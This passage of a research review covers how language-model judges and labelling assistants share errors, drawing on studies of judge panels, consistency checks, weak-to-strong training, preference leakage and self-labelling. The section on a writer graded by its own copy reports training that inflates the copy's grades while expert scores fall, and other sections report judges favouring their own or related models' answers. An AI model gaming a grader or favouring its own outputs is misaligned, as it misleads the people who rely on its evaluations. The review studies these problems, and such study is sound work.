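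On matters of taste, researchers have mostly measured whether models write similar things. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" in which many models give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2025 paper's similarity test was too easy to pass. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas passed simply because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original data passed two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but neither paper has a human baseline.

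Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. An assistant that would have written the same cliché may be less likely to point it out to a labeller. However, a cliché is not an error, and what models write doesn't show what they would approve as judges.

Two models' answers to open-ended prompts can help predict how often they make the same mistakes on other tasks. Tieman and Markou tested how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses to 100 such prompts together, after allowing for the responses' length and the characters they used. Responses that compress well together have similar wording and structure. Pairs of models with more similar responses shared more wrong answers on the ten benchmarks, although the association was modest (a correlation of about 0.22 after controlling for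 accuracy and similarity of meaning). Similarity of meaning alone was a poor predictor. A developer could use this kind of test to compare possible assistants without an answer key.

Another way to find shared errors without an answer key is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false claim with its true opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the check could not distinguish its consistent answers from correct ones.

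## Panels and pairs of models from different developers

If a copy of the trained model overlooks too many of its errors, a developer can use another company's model as the assistant, or have several models vote. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for voting. They had three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) mark answers to factual questions, and compared the panel's verdicts with human ones. On three sets of questions, the panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also beat each of its members on two of the sets, though Haiku alone did slightly better on the third. Pooling also reduced the judges' favouritism towards their own answers, which in one test each judge rated more highly than the other judges did.

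However, the judges were given a correct reference answer. Verga and colleagues call the task essentially fuzzy string matching, and GPT-4 did much better once they told it not to overthink. A judge that shares a false belief with the model that wrote the answer can still detect that the answer differs from the reference. The experiment therefore shows that a panel reduces the effect of quirks that vary from judge to judge, but it provides little evidence about errors that all the judges would make without the reference.

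### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models judged 1,000 pairs without seeing a reference answer. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli used their most common label as the answer key.

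Kohli converted the overlap between the judges' errors into a number of *effective votes*. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every judge's score has variance σ² and every two judges' scores have correlation φ. The average score of *k* judges then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\varphi\bigr]$$

The average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

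$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation φ among the nine judges was 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. Subsets of five judges give 1.96 on average. As the number of judges *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, here about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would provide as many effective votes as three independent ones.

Effective votes measure how much averaging steadies a panel's error rate, but they don't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. To study that accuracy, Kohli simulated judges who make the same kinds of mistakes as the real judges, and just as often, but vote independently. The experiment also covered two more sets of language puzzles and RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

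| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel vote | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 percentage points below independent voting, and it beat its best member only on the first task, by 0.2 points. The vote of 15 models on Colombian law also scored below its best member. Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best.

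RewardBench is the task closest to preference labelling, and the judges' errors were more correlated there than on the puzzles (φ = 0.44). The shortfall is small because the judges were rarely wrong. But every RewardBench item has a settled answer, so the result applies to mistakes about which response is better, not to questions of taste.

The number of effective votes on the first task barely changed, staying between 2.15 and 2.18, when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or made the sampling more random. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the number to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

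### What item difficulty explains

Separately built systems can fail together because some items are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Kohli tried to account for this with a simulation that sorted items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them and gave each judge a separate error pattern at each level. On the first task, this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels. On every puzzle task, at least two thirds of the shortfall remained.

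This doesn't refute the explanation from difficulty, because the simulation measured what people find hard. A sentence pair that nearly everyone labels alike may still be hard for language models, and Eckhardt and Lee's model counts that as difficulty. The distinction matters for labelling because when models fail together on items that people find easy, an attentive labeller can catch the error without help.

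All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the people had chosen the supposedly correct label. Some of the answers counted as shared errors are therefore defensible readings that a minority of people share.

### Cleverer voting and larger panels

Kohli tried giving more weight to better judges using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. The method rates judges who repeat one another's mistakes as reliable, and on the first task it did slightly worse than a simple majority. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which does require an answer key, added 0.2 points on that task and nothing on the others. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any task. A third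 method, which also used the measured correlations between judges, closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't work either. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. The panel contained just two same-family pairs, which is too few to say much about families in general. But the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items, and when Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven that remained were worth 1.93 votes, less than the 2.09 of an average group of seven.

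Adding more judges barely helps. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three kinds of puzzle and found that their panels supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's measure. Careful selection helped more. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two with other models from the pool. The best replacements made the judges' errors more varied but raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These swaps removed models ranked among the six most accurate and added models ranked fifteenth or lower. A weaker judge can therefore help a panel more than another strong one that makes the same mistakes, though finding these replacements required human labels.

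### People compared with panels

Human labels look more independent. Kohli estimated that ten people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three puzzle tasks. No group of ten people labelled all the items, so Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred available for each item.

Li and colleagues used a measure better suited to matters of opinion, which was how closely the share of judges choosing each label matched the share of people choosing it. On the three puzzle tasks, the 32 judges came about as close as two to four randomly chosen human labels per item would. On a separate test about whether online comments are toxic, a different panel of 32 came about as close as one and a half human labels would.

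Both comparisons favour people because human labels also define the correct answers. If most people share a mistake, it is counted as correct. The results still show that a panel of models is a poor substitute for asking several people when the aim is to learn what people think.

Agreement among judges can hide correlated blind spots. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, measuring how well the scores of pairs of raters correlated.

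| What the raters scored | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two questions, the models agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but the models agreed much less with people. Averaging scores from more models moved the result closer to the models' shared view but no closer to the human view. Most of the gap between models and people disappeared when the question had a checkable answer.

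In a separate test, models chose the better of two answers to medical questions, the same form that preference labels take. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.45 with one another and 0.13 with people. The data set can't be used to measure how well people agree with one another, so noise in the human choices may explain part of the difference.

### Using a panel for objections instead of votes

If one model in a panel of nine points to a real flaw, the labeller can check it, even if the other eight approved the answer. Kohli's figures for the first task allow a rough comparison between using a panel to assist a labeller in this way and having the panel vote.

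The nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. The majority vote was wrong on 251 of these, and at least one judge had the right label for 229 of those errors. A labeller who investigated every disagreement would have a chance to correct most of the panel's 280 errors, but would have to read about two thirds of the items, including 430 that the majority had already labelled correctly. On the other 29 errors, all nine judges gave the same wrong label. These make up 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same quality.

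The number of effective votes doesn't reveal how well a panel will do in either role. Chen proved that, with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each get 500 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and every two of them are wrong together on 250, as chance predicts. The formula gives three effective votes, but the errors could still fall in either of these ways:

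| | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | None wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | 250 | 0 | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| Second arrangement | 0 | 750 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The first panel is much better at voting, but the second is better at raising objections because at least one of its members is right on every question. Real panels tend to have more joint failures than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from those correlations, though the ratio is uncertain because the count is small.

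Chen recommends using a graded sample to estimate how often all the models fail together before building a panel. On a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time and at least one was right 96.7% of the time, so choosing among their answers could add at most 4.4 points. The methods Chen tried for predicting which model to trust on a given question gained almost nothing. A labeller who can check the competing answers might do better, but couldn't exceed 96.7% without finding correct answers that none of the models gave.

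### Why changing families barely reduced false agreement

Most labelling projects would use one assisting model, so the results for pairs matter more than those for panels. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge fixed claims from five data sets. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 with one method), but pairs from different families accepted the same false claims almost as often as pairs from the same family.

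Both can be true because, in the formula for joint errors, changing families can reduce the overlap due to correlation but not the overlap expected by chance. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe, simple classifiers trained on labelled claims, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The table covers the three families with more than one model and gives each part of the overlap as a share of all false claims.

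| Probe | Pair | Expected by chance | Due to correlation | Both accept the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

With the logistic probe, the figure for pairs from different families is 8.9% when all five families are included. The two extra families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. A developer who picks an unfamiliar assistant for diversity can likewise give up accuracy without noticing.

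Greater accuracy had a larger effect. Both models accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases when the researchers used written verdicts, and in 9.1% when they used mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the chance term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term barely changed. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the probes were trained on labelled examples.

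The invented batch of 1,000 questions shows the same effect. When each model gets 20% of the questions wrong, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces endorsed errors from about 98 to 82. Halving the assistant's error rate while keeping φ at 0.36 reduces them to about 63. More accurate models may share more errors, as Goel and colleagues found, but φ would have to rise above 0.51 before the more accurate assistant endorsed more errors than the less correlated one.

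Balancing a panel across model families can still offset judges' favouritism towards answers from their own family, though not a preference that all the families share. Awuni and colleagues found this favouritism, and also found that 18.5% of pairwise results changed when they replaced a balanced panel with a different mix of judges.

### Detecting shared errors from contradictions

Without an answer key, a developer can't measure how often two models accept the same false claim, but can sometimes prove that it happens. The *consistency floor* devised by Gorbett and colleagues uses pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

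Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and on 10 of them both accept the false claim. On 6 of those, both also accept the true one. The floor is then 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. On the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. That model's answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as correct answers.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the best guaranteed lower bound that such verdicts allow. They argue that if both models say that sixty-one is larger and deny that it is smaller, the models could both be right or both be wrong, and their verdicts would be the same either way. The only guaranteed upper bound is the rate at which the models agree on any claim at all, which is too high to be useful.

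The floor reveals the smallest fraction of shared errors when the models are most consistent. On three of the data sets, it revealed only 5% to 39% of the errors shared by probes that were trained on both claims in each pair. A model with a settled false belief will usually reject the opposite claim too, so a floor near zero doesn't show that two models have different blind spots. The guarantee fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

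A developer could check preference labels in a similar way by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. Judges in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the order changed. If two judges both choose whichever answer comes first, both are wrong in one of the two orders, unless the answers are equally good. This check would not detect a shared preference for long answers, because both judges would choose the longer answer in either order.

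### Why other families helped more with generated solutions

Lu and colleagues found that checking works best when the checker comes from a different model family, which seems to contradict the results on fixed claims. The experiments differ in several ways, each of which could explain part of the disagreement.

The study of fixed claims compared related and unrelated models, but no model checked itself, so the study can't show how much a developer gains by replacing an exact copy as the checker. Lu and colleagues included self-checking, which gave the smallest gains.

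The errors also had a different source, because neither model in a pair had written the fixed claims. When a model writes a solution, its mistakes are ones that look plausible to it, and they may look plausible to a related model for the same reasons. The medical image experiment by Jin and colleagues fits this explanation, since models were especially likely to accept their own errors.

The kind of task also matters. The largest gains from checking came in mathematics and logic, where a checker can test individual steps. Gorbett and colleagues collected a single yes-or-no verdict on each claim, with no reasoning beforehand, and many of the claims were factual. If a checker doesn't know a fact, being unrelated to the model that stated it does little to help. Finally, Lu and colleagues measured improvement in accuracy, which also rises when a strong checker is paired with a weak solver.

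The experiments are therefore compatible. Replacing a copy with an equally accurate model from another family should help most with faulty reasoning in the trained model's answers, and least with false beliefs that are common in training text. Testing the same pairs of models on both fixed claims and each other's answers would show how much the benefit differs between the two cases. For a particular project, a developer can measure how often each candidate assistant accepts known errors in the trained model's outputs.

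### Running code and consulting sources

Evidence from outside the models can be more independent than a second model's opinion. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) let judges built on OpenAI models run code and search the web. In the programming test, the judges compared two solutions to each of 310 competition problems, one correct and one by GPT-4 that had failed.

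Without tools, the judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Code execution raised the accuracy of a judge based on GPT-3.5 from 31% to 71%, and of one based on GPT-4o from 38% to 72%. The researchers suggest that the judges may have favoured code like their own. But the correct programs also differed in style, and the experiment had no judge from another developer, so it can't separate the two explanations. Running the programs overcame the bias in either case, while adding more judges of the same kind would have confirmed it.

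Even with the tools, the judges still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. A language model decided what to test and interpreted the results, so it could overlook the same unusual input as the model that wrote the program. On easy programming tasks, where the judges were already almost always right, running code made them up to nine percentage points less accurate.

Web search gave a less consistent benefit. On long factual answers into which the researchers had inserted errors, it raised a simple GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 81%. But a longer prompt that asked the judge to write its own answer first reached 78% without search and only 80% with it. On school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the longer prompt alone did better.

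A search can also repeat the original mistake, because a common misconception may appear both in the models' training text and in the pages it finds. In this system, a language model also judged what those pages showed. A specific document that settles the question, such as a contract or a court filing, is safer evidence than a general search, particularly if the labeller reads the relevant lines.

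### Unaided labels on a random sample

A developer can also have careful people label some items without any model's help, but the choice of items matters. In the batch of 1,000 questions with φ = 0.5, the assistant flags 160 of the trained model's answers as wrong, of which 80 are real errors and 80 are false alarms. Sending only those 160 to unaided experts would miss all 120 errors that the assistant endorses. A random sample of 160 questions would contain about 19 of them.

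Such a sample can correct an average even if it is too small to correct individual labels. Suppose there are *N* assisted labels *a*ᵢ, each scored 1 if the labeller preferred the longer answer and 0 otherwise. Experts then give unaided labels *u*ᵢ to a random sample *S* of *n* items. The corrected preference rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(u_i - a_i)$$

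Assisted labellers might prefer the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. In a sample of 500 of those comparisons, they might prefer it 61% of the time and experts 54%. Subtracting this seven-point difference from 60% gives a corrected rate of 53%. If the two kinds of label differed on 15% of the sampled comparisons, the standard error would be a little under two percentage points, so a seven-point difference would be large enough to show that assistance had tilted the labels. Li and colleagues mention this general approach, called prediction-powered inference, as a way to supplement a small set of human labels with model predictions.

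Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to an assistant that is a copy of the trained model.

The sample should come from the data that the developer is labelling. Gorbett and colleagues trained detectors to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. When the training labels came from the same data set, the detector for mass-mean probes ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time. With labels from other data sets, this fell to about 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the claims by the probes' uncertainty instead gave 71% and needed no additional labels.

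Unaided labels also contain errors. The labeller in the invented batch misses half of the trained model's mistakes when working alone, so a sample labelled at the usual speed would make the assisted labels look better than they are. The people labelling the sample need more time, relevant expertise or access to sources. They also have to avoid consulting a chatbot privately, because doing so would make their labels repeat the errors that the sample is supposed to reveal.

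## What happens when a model is trained on another model's labels

A wrong label does harm only if the model learns the error in training. The argument about shared mistakes depends on this happening, but models trained on faulty labels sometimes end up more accurate than the labels.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, demonstrated this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They were interested in a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model to stand in for the person:

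1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on true labels for a task.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well the student could have done.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, from the three accuracies:

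$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{true labels}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that always gave the same answer as its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct labels. On the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, and a more capable student did little to make up for a weaker teacher.

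A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already given it much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a simple mathematical version of this, in which the student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and supplies harder ones from its own pretraining. This only works if the student has knowledge that the teacher lacks. A model being trained has no such advantage over an assistant that is a copy of it, but it may have one over a hurried labeller.

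### Which errors students copy

The students in the OpenAI experiments often agreed with the teacher on more test items than the teacher got right, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every label once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

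Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data. To test what happens when errors are easy to fit, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed science questions. The teacher classifier used only some of the activity and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce the teacher's labels exactly.

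| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The teacher's own errors | Student little better than its labels |
| The same number of errors, placed at random | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| The teacher's own errors plus random ones | Student about as accurate as the teacher |

In the last case, training filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's. Equally accurate labels can therefore produce students of very different quality.

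In another test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the teacher's label and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The researchers also flipped labels on the longest questions, keeping the total number of errors the same as the teacher's. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. A bias towards long answers in preference labels could be just as easy to learn.

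Errors shared by the trained model and its assistant should also be easy to learn, because the trained model already makes them and can match the incorrect labels without changing its behaviour. Burns and colleagues did not test this case, since their teachers were always weaker than their students. But their results support the condition behind co-training, that one learner's mistakes should look random to the other.

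They also found a partial remedy: adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when these contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helps when the student is right and the teacher is wrong, but if both favour the same wrong answer, it would presumably strengthen the student's preference for that answer.

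### Similar teachers and smaller gains

Goel and colleagues repeated this kind of training with open models to see whether a student gains less from a teacher that resembles it. Four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters each labelled data for three students with 7 to 9 billion. Each of the 12 pairs worked on 15 language tasks with two possible answers. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. Training on true labels would have brought it to 86.3%.

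The researchers measured each teacher and student's similarity before this training, using CAPA, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The more similar the two were on a task, the less the student gained (*r* = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the teacher's initial lead in accuracy. Controlling for that lead weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. A theoretical paper, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), connects the student's advantage over its teacher with how much the two still disagree after training.

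The correlation is a poor guide to choosing a teacher, because similarity varied mostly from task to task and the 12 pairs differed little on any one task. It shows that students gained more on some tasks than on others, but reveals little about what would happen if a developer kept the task and replaced the teacher. Goel and colleagues also dropped three weaker teachers from the analysis after finding that training on weak teachers' labels made students worse on some tasks, so the correlation leaves out the cases in which bad labels did the most damage.

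Their other analysis is more informative about individual errors. They grouped the test questions by whether the teacher was right and whether a copy of the student trained on true labels was right. Then they measured how often the student trained on the teacher's labels was right in each group.

| | Copy trained on true labels was right | Copy trained on true labels was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher was right | 97.2% | 42.2% |
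| Teacher was wrong | 71.9% | 12.2% |

Where only the teacher was wrong, the student avoided the teacher's error 71.9% of the time, so it had not simply learned to imitate the teacher. It repeated the other 28% of these errors, compared with about 44% on the examples used for training, so some of the copying did not carry over to new questions. The 42.2% figure shows that students can also learn things from a teacher that they would not have learned from true labels on other examples.

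The bottom right cell covers the questions that both the teacher and the copy got wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, they gave the same wrong answer, and the student gave it too in nearly 88% of cases. Even the remaining 12% may be chance, because retraining a model on a different half of the data changed about a tenth of its answers. But the teacher's labels don't fully explain the shared errors, since the copy learned from true labels and still got these questions wrong. Some shared errors may remain even with the best labels of this kind.

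The published figures for each pair suggest that students are no more likely to copy an avoidable mistake from a teacher in their own model family. Where only the teacher was wrong, students avoided the error 72.6% of the time if the teacher came from their own family and 71.7% if it did not. There were only three same-family pairs, though, and a related teacher could still do harm by making more of the mistakes that its student can't avoid. The averages do not show how many questions fell into each cell.

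### Preferences that pass from teacher to student

A model can also learn its teacher's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

To measure favouritism, the researchers compared the win rate a student received from its own teacher with the average of the rates it received from both teachers in the contest. If its own teacher gives it 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and its own teacher's rate is 10 points higher, or 20% above the average. A real difference in quality between the students would affect both teachers' verdicts, so it largely cancels out.

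Favouritism averaged 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini when the students were Mistral models, and 27.9% when they were Qwen models. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| The model that wrote the training answers | Favouritism |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
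| A student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The second row bears on the premise that the next assisting model inherits the errors of the last. One student was trained on the judge's answers, and a second student was trained on the first student's answers. The judge favoured the second student almost as much as it favoured the first, so whatever caused this favouritism had survived two rounds of training.

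These students learned by imitating whole answers rather than from preference labels. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each teacher compared pairs of responses, and the student learned from those choices. Favouritism fell to 5.2%. A teacher evidently passes on much less of its style by choosing between answers than by writing them, at least over a single short round of training.

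Much of what the students inherited was superficial. When another model rewrote their answers to remove distinctive style, favouritism between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The experiment measured judges' preference for familiar answers and did not count factual errors, so it is better evidence about preferences than about false beliefs. Favouritism was also weakest on mathematical questions.

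### Models that label their own answers

If a labeller always accepts the verdict of an assistant that is a copy of the trained model, the model is in effect labelling its own answers. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this problem for image recognition in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on a few thousand labelled pictures and many more that the network labelled itself. The network became more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct, an effect they call confirmation bias.

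With 4,000 true labels, the network misclassified 11.40% of pictures in a ten-category test. Training on blends of two pictures and their labels made it less confident in each prediction, and the error rate fell to 7.16%. With 500 true labels, the error rate with blending alone was 32.10%. Also requiring a minimum number of truly labelled pictures in every batch of training data reduced the bias further. A regular supply of labels from outside the model therefore matters more when those labels are scarce.

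Language models now train on their own answers in a similar way. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model answers an unlabelled question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and earns a reward for each answer that matches. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this label can be wrong. A small sample may happen to favour an answer the model doesn't usually give, or the model's usual answer may itself be wrong.

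For a question with two options, let ρ be the chance that a single answer is right and *m* the number of answers, taken independently. Then

$$P(\text{wrong label}) \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2} \quad \text{if } \rho > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$P(\text{wrong label}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2} \quad \text{if } \rho < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five answers gives the right label 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 answers does so about 98% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the same votes give the *wrong* label 68% and about 98% of the time. More sampling therefore reduces random errors but makes errors from blind spots more consistent. Wang and colleagues note that a wrong majority can look highly reliable, and that nobody can generally identify it without outside supervision.

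Self-labelling still raises average accuracy. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that it raised a small Qwen mathematics model's accuracy from 23.0% to 45.9% across three benchmarks. The model was trained on the test questions, but without their answers. Some of the gains in these experiments may come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit, because another model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 0% to 36.4% on one benchmark.

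Self-labelling also helped more on easy questions than on hard ones. On the easiest level of one benchmark, it raised the Qwen mathematics model's score from 25.9% to 95.0%, but on the hardest level only from 22.3% to 47.0%. The majority answer was wrong more often on harder benchmarks. Liao and colleagues describe how training can reinforce these errors. The popular wrong answer earns a reward, so the model gives it more often, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. When they gave extra votes to answers that agreed with the result of running code, the model's average score rose to 48.8%. The improvement over plain voting was largest on the hardest questions.

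A model's review of its own answers is a less independent check. *TRUER* (2026) warns that when a model compares its own candidate answers, the comparison may share the reasoning errors that made the majority answer wrong. Some methods also train a checker on majority answers. A wrong majority can then bias the checker, which is a smaller-scale case of a model inheriting errors from the labels it is trained on.

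Voting helps little with open-ended writing, because no two answers are identical. A model labelling such work has to judge quality, so self-preference becomes a problem again. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that several highly capable models favoured their own answers over others that two benchmark judges had scored about the same.

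### A writer graded by its own copy

The experiment closest to the full argument is in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write research plans. In the baseline, another instance of the same model graded the work, and reinforcement learning rewarded high grades. Claude Opus, a stronger model, stood in for a human expert and scored the results.

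The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, while the grades from the model's own copy kept rising. At its best point, training on the copy's grades had achieved 39% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores for Haiku, and only 8% for Qwen. Ye and Benton used the expert to find that point, so a developer without an expert might do worse.

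The argument predicts this result, but the copies were also weaker graders than the expert. The experiment did not include an unrelated model of the same strength, which might have failed just as badly. For Haiku, the expert was also a related model, since Anthropic built both.

Ye and Benton then trained the graders on the expert's written feedback and updated them as the writers improved. With these graders, Qwen achieved about 80% of the possible improvement using up to 20 times fewer expert reviews than direct training, and all of it using three times fewer. Haiku achieved all of it using ten times fewer. A grader can evidently start from the same model as the writer and still be useful if it learns enough from an outside source. But the same expert also scored the results, so the scores would not reveal any blind spots it had.

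### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have compared the results of training the same model on labels from people helped by a copy of it, people helped by an unrelated model, and people working alone. The CriticGPT team thought that even comparing models trained with and without critiques would be too expensive.

Such an experiment would need a crossed design with at least two models to train, because one assistant may simply be better than the other. A copy of each model would serve as an assistant and help label both models' outputs. Labellers would be randomly assigned to conditions and given the same time per item, and every condition would produce the same number of labels.

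| | Helped by A's copy | Helped by B's copy | No model help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Model B | 11% | 10% | 13% |

Someone who trained only model A would conclude that using its own copy cost three percentage points. But B's copy is the better assistant for both models. If *e* with two subscripts is the error rate of the first model after training with help from the second model's copy, the average cost of using a relative is

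$$\frac{(e_{AA} - e_{AB}) + (e_{BB} - e_{BA})}{2} = \frac{3 - 1}{2} = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

The other two points come from the difference in ability. Jin and colleagues used the same crossed design with medical images but did not train any model on the verdicts.

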